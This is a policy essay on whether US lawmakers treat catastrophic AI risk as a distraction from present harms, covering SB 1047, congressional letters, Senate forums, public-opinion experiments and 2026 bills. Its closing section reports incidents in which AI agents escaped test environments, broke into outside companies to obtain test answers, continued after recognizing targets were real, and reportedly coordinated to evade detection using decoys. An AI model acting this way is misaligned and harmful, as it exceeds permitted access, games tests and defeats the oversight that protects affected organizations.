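This is a good argument for addressing present harms first, but a weaker one for doing nothing about catastrophe, since Congress may have no chance to legislate after the first one. It also depends on the claim that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms, which researchers have since tested in experiments. Even well-documented harms may be hard to legislate against. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a computer science degree, gave biased hiring software and facial recognition as examples of a problem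 that is "much harder to figure out", according to MeriTalk's *Rep Lieu Congress Keying on Most Harmful AI Scenarios*.

### What SB 1047 would have required

Democrats in Congress made this argument most fully against SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it that February. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes an early version, which would have imposed duties on developers of powerful models and on companies that supplied them with computing power. It would also have created a public computing cluster, CalCompute, and a state body to oversee the developers.

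Wiener amended the bill several times and dropped the oversight body in August. The final text covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers had to:

- write a safety plan, guard the model against theft, and be able to shut down every copy under their control, all before training began;
- test whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and hold it back if the risk was unreasonable;
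- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026;
- report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

"Critical harm" meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on vital infrastructure; similar damage from a model acting largely on its own; or another comparably grave harm. All of these are catastrophic risks, but most fall far short of extinction.

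*Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. The letter pointed out that the bill included no licensing system and did not require companies to get a government agency's permission to train a model.

### Lofgren's letter

On August 7, 2024, the same day as the professors' letter, Zoe Lofgren wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She said she rarely commented on state legislation but felt obliged to as the House Science Committee's ranking member. She added that she firmly supported rules against "demonstrable risks to public safety".

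She began with the science of AI safety, which she said was "still in its infancy". Developers had no standard test to determine with confidence whether a model might cause a critical harm, yet by her account the bill based liability on guidance from industry and NIST that did not exist. This is a serious problem for a law with penalties, because a company can't follow an unwritten standard. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published plans by then for testing their own models for dangerous abilities, so rough methods were available. Under the final text, developers had to consider outside guidance but did not have to follow it, and they were held to a standard of reasonable care, which courts have long applied to new technologies.

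Lofgren wrote that the bill seemed "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored misinformation, discrimination, nonconsensual deepfakes, environmental damage and lost jobs. She saw little scientific evidence that advanced models had led to mass casualties or new weapons, but "ample evidence" of discrimination and misinformation.

Lofgren cited a 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues to support her claim that evidence was lacking. They had looked at studies of the misuse of models that anyone can download, and found that most did not measure how much danger these models add to what people can already do with a search engine. They concluded that the research was too limited to settle the matter. This supports Lofgren's claim, but it doesn't show that the models were safe.

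Her complaint about neglected harms is weaker because California was already acting on some of them. In the month before he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed 17 bills on generative AI, several of them about deepfakes. She objected that SB 1047 left out misinformation and bias, but Cruz objects that federal AI safety work covers them, so a bill that satisfied her on this point would have confirmed his fears.

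Lofgren's longest objection concerned open-source models. Like other opponents of the bill, she expected liability for misuse to stop developers from publishing such models. She also thought a required "kill switch" would deter entrepreneurs, who would not build a product on a model its developer could turn off at any time. She cited a federal report from the previous month that recommended the government monitor open models instead of restricting them.

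The final text addressed part of this objection. The shutdown duty applied only to copies the developer controlled, so a startup could have kept running a model it had downloaded. Anyone who spent more than $10 million modifying a model would have taken over the legal duties for the result. But the original developer would have remained responsible for cheaper modifications, and stripping the safeguards from a downloaded model costs very little, so a company that published a highly capable model would have had good reason to worry. Lofgren acknowledged that the dangers might justify such a precaution but said that "current evidence suggests otherwise", so her opposition on this point depended on what researchers knew in 2024.

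Her remaining objection was economic. She feared that companies would incorporate elsewhere or keep their models out of California, and gave the example of Meta, which had decided not to release some advanced models in Europe because of what she called precautionary rules. The example gives her little support, because Meta's main complaint at the time was about European privacy law, which protects people from a present harm. Wiener maintained that the bill would apply to any developer doing business in California, so moving a headquarters would not have avoided it. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) disagreed with several of her claims and described innovation and public safety as complementary goals.

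Lofgren supported SB 1047's whistleblower protections and CalCompute, but she asked the legislature to set the rest of the bill aside for further study. At the 2023 House Science hearing, she had already called a licensing system for large models "very daunting" and leaned toward registration, which might let outsiders audit them without making companies ask for permission. SB 1047 required audits but not licenses, so it was closer to what she had preferred in 2023 than her letter suggests.

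### The request for a veto

On August 15, eight of California's 40 House Democrats asked Newsom to veto the bill, which the legislature had not yet passed. They were Lofgren, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Luis Correa. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* describes this as an unusual step for members of Congress. The eight repeated much of Lofgren's earlier letter. According to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024), they called the bill "skewed toward addressing extreme misuse scenarios and hypothetical existential risks". Mentioning misuse made their criticism more accurate than Lofgren's, because most of the bill's critical harms involved people using AI as a weapon.

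In *Pelosi Statement in Opposition to California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, said that many members of Congress considered the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" and referred readers to Lofgren's letter and the one to Newsom. She wanted California to help small entrepreneurs and universities, not big technology companies, lead in AI. She did not compare present harms with catastrophic ones.

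Lofgren and Eshoo wrote again on August 19, this time to Robert Rivas, the speaker of the state assembly. In that letter, also published by House Science Committee Democrats, they mentioned their part in writing the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. They said the act "focused heavily on the sociotechnical risks" of AI, meaning those that arise from how people and institutions use it. Khanna had issued a separate statement, reprinted in Opportunity Now's *Silicon Valley Reps*, that began with the need to protect workers.

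These members combined several objections that call for different remedies:

| Objection to SB 1047 | Subject | What might answer it |
|---|---|---|
| It neglected misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes | Present harms | A broader bill, or separate ones |
| It relied on tests and standards that were not ready | State of the science | Money for NIST, or a later start date |
| It made developers answer for modified open models | Innovation | Narrower liability |
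| It would drive companies out of California | Innovation | A federal law |

If Wiener had added chapters on deepfakes and discrimination, he would have answered only the objection about present harms and made the bill more burdensome for companies. The two innovation objections point toward less regulation. They are close to what Cruz says about regulatory overreach, and they match the case Google and other companies were making in Sacramento. The members' letters are therefore weaker evidence that they saw existential risk as a distraction from present harms than the much-quoted sentence about "hypothetical existential risks" suggests.

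After the veto on September 29, Lofgren praised Newsom and said that any framework for AI risk "should be based on empirical data". She also wanted the federal government to handle the issue, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024).

Supporters of the bill thought Congress was in no position to say this. In *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply from the youth group Encode Justice, Gandhi was surprised that members "mired in gridlock" in Congress would try to obstruct a state. Senator Wiener's office complained that developers of extremely powerful systems would "face no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". MacKenzie reports in *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto* that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the members to pass the parts of SB 1047 they had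 said they liked, including whistleblower protections, as federal law.

The critics had a point, because a member who says that only Congress should regulate the most powerful models ought to have a federal bill to offer. Two years later, Congress had still not passed a general law on those models. California had meanwhile enacted the milder SB 53, and Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that how the state carries it out matters for AI policy across the country and abroad.

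### Schumer's forums and the doomsday session

In the Senate, Chuck Schumer tried to cover both kinds of harm in nine AI Insight Forums, which he held between September and December 2023 with Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young and Democrat Martin Heinrich. More than 150 experts took part. Only one forum was about catastrophe, while five dealt mainly with nearer-term issues: jobs, high-impact uses such as lending and health care, elections, privacy and liability, and transparency and copyright.

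That session, titled "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", took place on December 6. Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, said that he wanted to discuss the risks "in concrete and sober terms" without causing panic. He then gave each of the 17 participants 30 seconds to state their "p(doom)", their estimated probability of an AI catastrophe, and their "p(hope)".

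*US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) records some of the answers. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for two decades, gave a figure in the double digits. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, classed the danger with other unproven risks, such as physicists accidentally creating a black hole. Several people said zero. Stuart Russell remarked that these were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in AI. Russell takes a side in the dispute, but if he was right, industry figures in the room were playing down the danger, whereas Cruz accuses them of exaggerating it.

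The session on existential risk drew little of the Senate's attention. Besides the four hosts, only two senators, Tammy Baldwin and Alex Padilla, came to any part of it. Five others came to the forum on national security the same day.

Janet Haven, who runs the research institute Data & Society, told the forum in *Written Statement of Janet Haven* (2023) that uncontrollable superintelligence belonged to "the realm of thought experiments" and that such scenarios "should not distract Congress" from harms Americans were already suffering. Her examples included racially biased medical treatment, arbitrary decisions about benefits, and civil rights abuses in policing. She argued that the politicians who tried to prevent a nuclear war knew what the bombs did to people, but that no comparable evidence existed for AI.

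Haven called hypothetical threats "unprovable and unfalsifiable". This may be true of a vague prophecy, but researchers can test whether a given model can help someone make a poison. She knew this, because in the same statement she praised researchers who had tested whether AI could help create new poisons and biological weapons.

Haven called catastrophe a risk that Congress should take into account, and she argued that the rules needed for present harms would also help with future ones. She wanted Congress to mandate testing, evaluation and reporting, and to protect people's option not to use AI that fails. Bengio and Russell, who were in the same room, also wanted mandatory safety tests, and Haven disagreed with them mainly about what Congress should look for first.

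She also pointed out that an aligned system can still do harm if its developer intends it to, which people who worry about loss of control sometimes overlook. No technical work on alignment would fix that, so she wanted the public to have a say in what AI is for.

In *The false choice holding up congressional action on AI*, published in The Hill shortly before the forum, Marc Rotenberg and Okezue Bell, another participant, argued that Congress did not have to choose between the two kinds of harm. They blamed the feud between AI ethics and AI risk experts for Congress's failure to act on either. Schumer (2023) took a similar position at the end of the session. In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, he called for enforceable guardrails against "short-term risks like bias" and misinformation as well as long-term risks, and said that alignment research was key to reducing existential risk.

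### What the 2024 roadmap recommended

The four senators who hosted the forums, known as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published their policy roadmap on May 15, 2024. The roadmap's introduction lists "potential doomsday scenarios" among the concerns that had brought the senators together, but its list of the forums shortens the title of the doomsday session to "Safeguarding Against AI Risks".

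Its recommendations on both kinds of risk were mild. On present harms, the senators encouraged committees to look for gaps in how consumer protection and civil rights laws apply to AI, and to consider bills on deepfakes, fraud and AI-generated sexual images of children. On bias, they only acknowledged that "some have concerns" and suggested that committees explore how AI affects different groups. On catastrophic risk, they supported funding for the AI Safety Institute and for assessing AI-enhanced chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They also wanted committees to work out when the law should require tests before a model's release, but they did not propose such a requirement.

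They were much more definite about spending. They wanted the government to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI innovation outside defense as soon as possible.

Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* counts a single mention of existential risk in the roadmap and related material. That count is too low because it omits the doomsday scenarios in the introduction, but the article is right that the senators largely avoided the subject. People concerned about present harms were also dissatisfied. Miller and Hendrix (2024), in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*, found that the praise came from some industry voices, such as IBM's chief executive. Frazier (2024), in *The Road to Regulating AI*, reports criticism of the roadmap's focus on innovation and its lack of detail. A commentator who worries about catastrophe complained in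 *The Schumer Report on AI (RTFB)* that "mundane risks" as well as existential ones would arise faster than Congress could pass laws. The roadmap, at least, put support for the industry ahead of addressing either kind of harm.

### How many Democrats have called it a distraction

None of the prominent statements by elected Democrats from 2023 to 2026 calls existential risk a distraction outright. Somebody may have said it in a local interview or an exchange at a hearing, but it has not been a common Democratic position. At least nine have ranked existential risk below other dangers or complained that a bill gave it too much weight:

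| Position | Elected Democrats |
|---|---|
| Called existential risk a distraction outright | None in the prominent statements |
| Said SB 1047 favored hypothetical existential risks over demonstrable ones | Lofgren, Eshoo, Khanna, Peters, Cárdenas, Bera, Barragán, Correa |
| Named other dangers as the greatest | Mark Warner |
| Endorsed the objections to SB 1047 without ranking the risks | Pelosi |

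Warner, a Virginia senator, said in September 2023 that the two greatest threats from AI were disrupted elections and lost faith in public markets (Mitchell, 2023, *Senate Intelligence Chair Warner cites AI security concerns on elections, public markets*). By April 2026 he was most alarmed about jobs and cybersecurity. Semafor's *Sen. Warner says job disruptions from AI are a 'hair on fire'* (2026) reports his prediction that unemployment among recent college graduates would reach 30 percent within two years. He was ranking dangers by urgency, which does not mean he thought the lower-ranked ones were unreal.

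Advocates and witnesses have been much blunter, and their words are easily misattributed to politicians who agree with them on other things. Chowdhury was appearing as a witness when she told the House Science Committee that "we are so far away from a Terminator". Sarah Myers West, who runs a research group, says in the AI Now Institute's *Big Tech moves fast DC doesn't* that fearmongering about future harms "can distract" from present ones. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, an opinion essay from outside Congress, treats wrongful arrests and deepfake pornography as the real threat from AI. Disconnect's *Bernie Sanders has AI policy all wrong* contrasts Sanders with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat who has worked on deepfakes and warned about an AI financial bubble, but the charge that talk of superintelligence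 distracts people comes from the blogger rather than from Ocasio-Cortez.

Other Democrats took existential risk seriously well before 2026. Lieu signed the 2023 statement on extinction and was still concerned a year later, when he and Sara Jacobs were trying to require human involvement in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. In April 2024, Jack Reed of Rhode Island, Mitt Romney and two other senators proposed federal oversight of the most advanced models. In *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, Sanders lists jobs, privacy and children's wellbeing alongside a "very real fear" that a superintelligent AI could take control of the planet.

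### The party's position in late 2026

By autumn 2026, senior Senate Democrats were treating catastrophic risk as a priority. Cantwell's position had changed considerably in a few months. In March she was open to negotiating a national standard that would assure people that AI was safe and "respectful of people's work", according to AI & Tech Brief's *Cantwell signals openness on AI framework* (2026). The bill she backed that year with John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, and two Republicans relied on voluntary standards, and the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill* presents it mainly as a way to keep the United States ahead in AI.

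Cantwell's October 7 framework would make NIST's standards binding and require them to address cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, and agents that escape from secure tests. The Senate Commerce Committee says developers should not release a covered model until an independent audit confirms it meets the standards. This is stricter than SB 1047, which would have let developers judge their own models before release and required yearly audits. Cantwell also proposes separate standards for open-source models, which would at least take account of Lofgren's concern about them.

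The framework covers present harms too, with sections on children's use of AI, training for workers, and human oversight when AI helps make consequential decisions about people. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that it has no legislative text. A committee aide told Roll Call that it might become more than one bill, and that the penalties, possibly including criminal ones, had yet to be negotiated. If Democrats split it, they will have to decide whether the bill on catastrophic risk or the one on children and workers goes first.

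In July, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, posted on her website the text of a bill on catastrophic risk, *The Frontier Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026). The bill counts "loss of control" as a critical safety incident. It excludes harm from information that people could easily find elsewhere, which deals with the problem Kapoor and colleagues raised about measuring added danger.

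Hickenlooper went further than Cantwell after the election. On November 19 he wrote to Schumer and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who were competing to become majority leader, and named affordability, accountability and AI safety as three priorities for the party. He warned of a growing short-term risk of "a catastrophic incident" (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He wanted a plan from the first day that included outside evaluation of models and protection against cyberattacks and biological threats. He also asked them to consider a select committee on AI and a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable versions of themselves without human direction.

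The present harms in Hickenlooper's letter are mostly economic: entry-level jobs, energy bills, and data centers' water use. He does not mention discrimination, misinformation or deepfakes, three of the five harms that Lofgren had accused Wiener of neglecting.

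## Whether talk of catastrophe crowds out present harms

Hickenlooper's letter doesn't show that talk of catastrophe displaced the subjects he left out, because he might have omitted them anyway. Someone who considers existential risk a distraction could point to those omissions, but the claim is that present harms would get more attention if people talked less about catastrophe. That could be true of the public's worries, press coverage or the time Congress spends on AI, and evidence about one is only weak evidence about the others.

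### What the public worries about

The best evidence concerns the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments from 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. The researchers recruited all of them through Prolific, a website that finds participants for research, and balanced the samples by ideology and gender.

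Three groups of participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text. The first group read about existential risk, the second about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Depending on the study, participants rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

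The table gives the effect of the existential headlines in points on the rating scale. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses.

| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
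| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing an existential disaster. Distraction would have lowered their ratings of immediate harms, but only one rating fell. In Study 2, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, but the difference narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051). The drop did not reappear in Study 3. That study had no British participants, however, so an effect among British people remains possible. Participants in Study 3 thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whatever they had read.

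These experiments test a mild form of distraction. Participants read only five headlines, far less than years of warnings. The control group read nothing, so the experiments don't show what happens when a story about extinction replaces one about a wrongful arrest, as may happen in a newspaper. Participants could also rate both kinds of harm highly, whereas a committee that spends an afternoon on one can't spend it on the other. The researchers asked some participants to rank outcomes, which forces a choice, but their published test of distraction uses the ratings. Hoes was suitably careful when she told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

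Later research adds little direct evidence. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk, but the survey measured changes in their views of existential risk, not in their interest in other harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for advocacy groups, argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilize people for long. They find that concern rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, talk of extinction may be too unpersuasive to draw much attention away from present harms.

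*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI systems as if they were people, still calls the question contested. It accepts Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against the claim that talk of catastrophe distracts individuals from present harms. But it cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible, and it considers the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention an open question.

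### What the press covers

Existential risk has received a small share of news coverage of AI's negative effects. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, and used an OpenAI model to sort the negative effects they described. Of the 16,312 articles that described any, 50.6 percent covered societal risks such as lost jobs and political deception, 32.9 percent covered legal and rights-related risks, 13 percent covered discrimination and bias, and 7.2 percent covered existential risk. The share covering existential risk was higher in right-leaning outlets (9.1 percent) than in left-leaning ones (6.8 percent).

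The figures are approximate, because about 15 percent of the 1,060 model labels the researchers checked were plainly wrong. The researchers also counted advice on building biological weapons under "content safety", so the share for catastrophic risk as a whole would be higher. Nor can we tell from a share of coverage what editors would have printed otherwise. Still, a subject that appears in one article in 14 can't have taken much space from other subjects, although it may have appeared disproportionately often on front pages.

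### The argument, premise by premise

People who call existential risk a distraction usually have institutions in mind as well as readers. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct their argument from articles and interviews. Most of these researchers are philosophers, but Uuk also works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

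- it increases hype and investment in AI;
- technology executives dominate policy discussions and argue for self-regulation;
- AI companies frame public debate around future risks;
- political leaders focus their legislative proposals on future AI.

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today. The conclusion follows from the two premises, so the argument's strength depends on whether they are true.

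Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Funding for generative AI did rise almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is the simpler explanation, since it could have prompted both the investment and the worry. Executives are prominent in the debate, but they had money and influence before it began, and executives in other industries, such as tobacco, used their influence to play down dangers.

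The researchers find limited evidence that companies steer debate toward future risks. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, the company's chief executive called the results unacceptable and Google took the feature offline. In the Senate hearings that Leach analyzed, the promise of enormous benefits, rather than future risks, drew attention away from current harms.

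The last effect matters most for Congress. Swoboda and colleagues cite the parts of Biden's order that address present harms, California's deepfake laws and Newsom's veto of SB 1047 as evidence that politicians have not neglected the present. The veto is poor evidence because the complaint is about wasted time, and legislators had already spent more than six months on SB 1047 before Newsom vetoed it. The deepfake laws are much better evidence because they show that one legislature could pass bills on both kinds of harm in the same session.

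The researchers dispute the second premise, arguing that attention is not always zero-sum. They report that public interest in AI ethics and funding for groups that work on it have held steady or grown. They concede some trade-offs, for example that a developer might remove bias from its training data, which could do little against an existential threat.

The first premise therefore fails mainly because we lack evidence that talk of existential risk caused the four effects. The second premise is false as a general rule, but it is more plausible for a committee, because its calendar can't expand the way public attention can.

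### Which bills moved

Few AI bills of any kind advanced in 2023 and 2024. *A+AI* (2024) cites a count of about 95 AI bills in Congress by the end of May 2024 and reports that almost none had advanced. The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, counted more than 120 during Biden's presidency and found them concentrated on "mitigating harms" and on the government's own use of AI. In September 2024, the House Science Committee approved nine AI bills. The ones Axios (2024) describes deal with education, small businesses, the workforce and computing power for researchers, so they were not mainly about catastrophic or present harms.

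The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* examines 147 AI-related laws and provisions enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. All but 36 came from annual defense bills. Most order studies, support research or bring experts together, and the Observatory found very few that place concrete requirements on AI systems. The study's categories don't separate catastrophic from present harms. "Safety", for instance, covers both military vehicles that must work without GPS and defenses against AI-assisted biological attacks. But the count suggests that Congress gave both kinds of harm less attention than it gave defense and the promotion of AI.

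More happened after that, and the main bills can be sorted by the harm they address:

| Bill | Main concern | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act | Present harms: sexual deepfakes | Became law in May 2025 |
| GUARD Act | Present harms: chatbots that endanger children | Passed Senate Judiciary unanimously, April 30, 2026 |
| Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act | Present harms: undisclosed AI content | Passed House Science 35–0, June 25, 2026 |
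| AI Security and Innovation Act | Largely catastrophic risk: tests of advanced models | Passed House Science 29–0, June 25, 2026 |
| Secure AI Development Act | Largely catastrophic risk: tests before release | Introduced in the Senate, July 21, 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Catastrophic risk | Introduced in the House, July 23, 2026 |

Bills on present harms got further. The law firm Steptoe (2026), in a selective tracker updated on August 3, lists the Take It Down Act as the only one enacted. Senator Hawley's office reports in *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026) that the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots solicit children to harm themselves, passed committee. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, was still waiting in House Energy and Commerce in early September, according to LegiScan's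 *US HB9925* (2026).

Congress has done more about sexual deepfakes than about catastrophic risk, which suggests that talk of catastrophe has not crowded out present harms. But the comparison is not conclusive, because Congress had been working on deepfakes for longer, and a bill against sexual images of real people is easier to support than one about models that don't exist yet.

The House Science markup of June 25, 2026, is a more direct test, because members took up both kinds of bill on the same day. Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, was a leading sponsor of both the bill on deceptive content and the AI Security and Innovation Act, which she introduced with Jay Obernolte. The latter would write the former AI Safety Institute into law and have it measure risks from the most advanced systems, according to Congresswoman Foushee's office (2026). No member voted against either bill.

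Some proposals on children did fail that day. House Science Committee Republicans record that Foushee withdrew an amendment that would have added child safety assessments to the testing bill. But Obernolte also withdrew one that would have raised the testing center's authorized funding to $100 million, so proposals on both child safety and testing were dropped. In her office's *Ranking Member Lofgren Applauds Passage of Ten AI Bills* (2026), Zoe Lofgren said Republicans had struck down or barred Democratic proposals on young people's exposure to AI, data centers and community colleges, with the threat that a whole bill might otherwise be lost. Her account attributes the failures to the majority party rather than to a preoccupation with catastrophe.

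The same members often work on both kinds of harm. Hawley wrote the GUARD Act and, with Blumenthal, the 2025 bill on federal testing. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders in September 2026 for a vote on their AI bill. Scott Peters, one of the eight Democrats who asked Newsom to veto SB 1047, later became a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Jay Obernolte's office, 2026).

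Discrimination, the harm critics mention most often, is missing from the table, as they could fairly reply. But that gap predates the warnings of catastrophe in Congress. Democrats introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would make companies assess their automated decisions for bias and other harms, in 2019 and 2022. Congress passed neither version. Republican opposition to rules on bias explains the later failures at least as well as distraction by talk of catastrophe does.

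Competition is more likely on the floor, where the same few leaders schedule bills from every committee. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on September 17 that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Bills on testing and bills on deceptive content were all still waiting, so neither group had moved ahead of the other.

Other subjects and obstacles also held bills back. R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) describes the race with China as the dominant concern about AI in Congress and state regulation as a major subject of dispute. Belmore's *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (2026) reports that Mark Warner asked the Senate in late September 2026 to pass an AI safety bill by unanimous consent, and Cruz objected. That one objection was enough to block passage, regardless of how much time the Senate had.

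### What would settle the question for committees

Surveys can't show how committees divide their time, because party leaders, donors, colleagues and the news also influence the agendas chairs set. A committee could stop holding hearings on present harms even if voters remained just as concerned about them. A scare about catastrophe could also help other AI bills if it led leaders to set aside time for AI in general.

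A better test would count the hours each committee spends on each kind of harm in hearings and markups, and the staff it assigns to each. Researchers could then compare the months before and after a sudden alarm, such as OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that an agent had escaped a test environment and broken into outside systems. Tech Policy Press (2026) reports that members introduced several bills on the security of advanced AI that month. Committees with no role in those bills could serve as a comparison group, and interviews with staff could establish which hearings the committees had postponed or dropped.

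The researchers would have to count the hours committees spend on present harms as well as the share of hearings devoted to them. If a committee held ten hearings on present harms one year, then ten on present harms and ten on catastrophe the next, the share on present harms would fall by half even though the committee spent no less time on them.

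## Whether the danger is still theoretical

The case for putting present harms first is strongest if catastrophe remains hypothetical. In 2024, opponents of AI safety bills could say that nobody had seen the kind of damage the bills were meant to prevent. Lofgren came close to saying this in her letter opposing SB 1047.

A member who calls the danger theoretical could mean that no AI catastrophe has happened, that none is possible, or that none is near enough to justify a law. None had happened by 2024, and none has happened since. But this doesn't show that a catastrophe is impossible, since every kind of disaster has a first case. Members vote on whether one is near enough to justify a law, which is a judgment about timing and the consequences of waiting. The events of 2026 are mostly relevant to the second and third claims.

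### A roundtable in April

Some Republicans were worried before anything had publicly gone wrong. On April 16, 2026, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked the invited experts whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction", according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Representative Dave Min, 2026). Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, had no faith that Congress would set sensible limits and feared that in ten years it would find "the house is on fire".

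Robert Atkinson, who founded the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, told the members, "I don't think it's going to kill us." He also said the federal government should seriously fund AI safety research, because people need to know much more about how the models work. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, was more enthusiastic, comparing one company's automated factories to Star Trek and asking what congressional districts could do to attract AI firms.

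Many of those present brought up Mythos, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected customers because it was so good at hacking. They worried about what people might do with it. They didn't know that Anthropic's models were breaking into outside organizations without anyone asking them to, in incidents that began that month.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed

On July 16, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, reported an unusually automated attack on its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible. The company had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' hacking ability. The models left the closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

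OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic found three more break-ins and described them on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | July 21, 2026 | July 30, 2026 |
| Models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and a research model |
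| Who was affected | Hugging Face, and four accounts on four other services | Three organizations that Anthropic did not name |
| Who noticed | Hugging Face and OpenAI, separately | Anthropic, in its later review |
| The company's explanation | The models were "hyperfocused" on a narrow test goal | The models mistook real systems for part of an exercise |

OpenAI had tried to keep its models off the open internet, but they found a way onto it. Anthropic's models had internet access because of a misunderstanding between the company and a contractor, although the models had been told they had none. They usually treated the real organizations as part of a simulation. Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three, recognized in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company but carried on. The newest model stopped when it worked out that its target was real. Anthropic warns that three incidents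 are too few to show that newer models behave better.

The known damage was small. In the worst of Anthropic's cases, a model got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the immediate consequences at Hugging Face were also limited, but that similar behavior inside a hospital or a power grid could have done much more harm.

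Later accounts made OpenAI look worse. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a monitoring tool had alerted the company to suspicious activity on June 27, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. Richard Blumenthal wrote to Altman that the agents had set up their own message board, coordinated to avoid detection, and planned for some of them to "sacrifice" themselves as decoys.

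### What Congress asked

On July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, House members introduced a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In August, 51 House Democrats signed two letters asking OpenAI and Anthropic to explain how their agents had escaped (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*).

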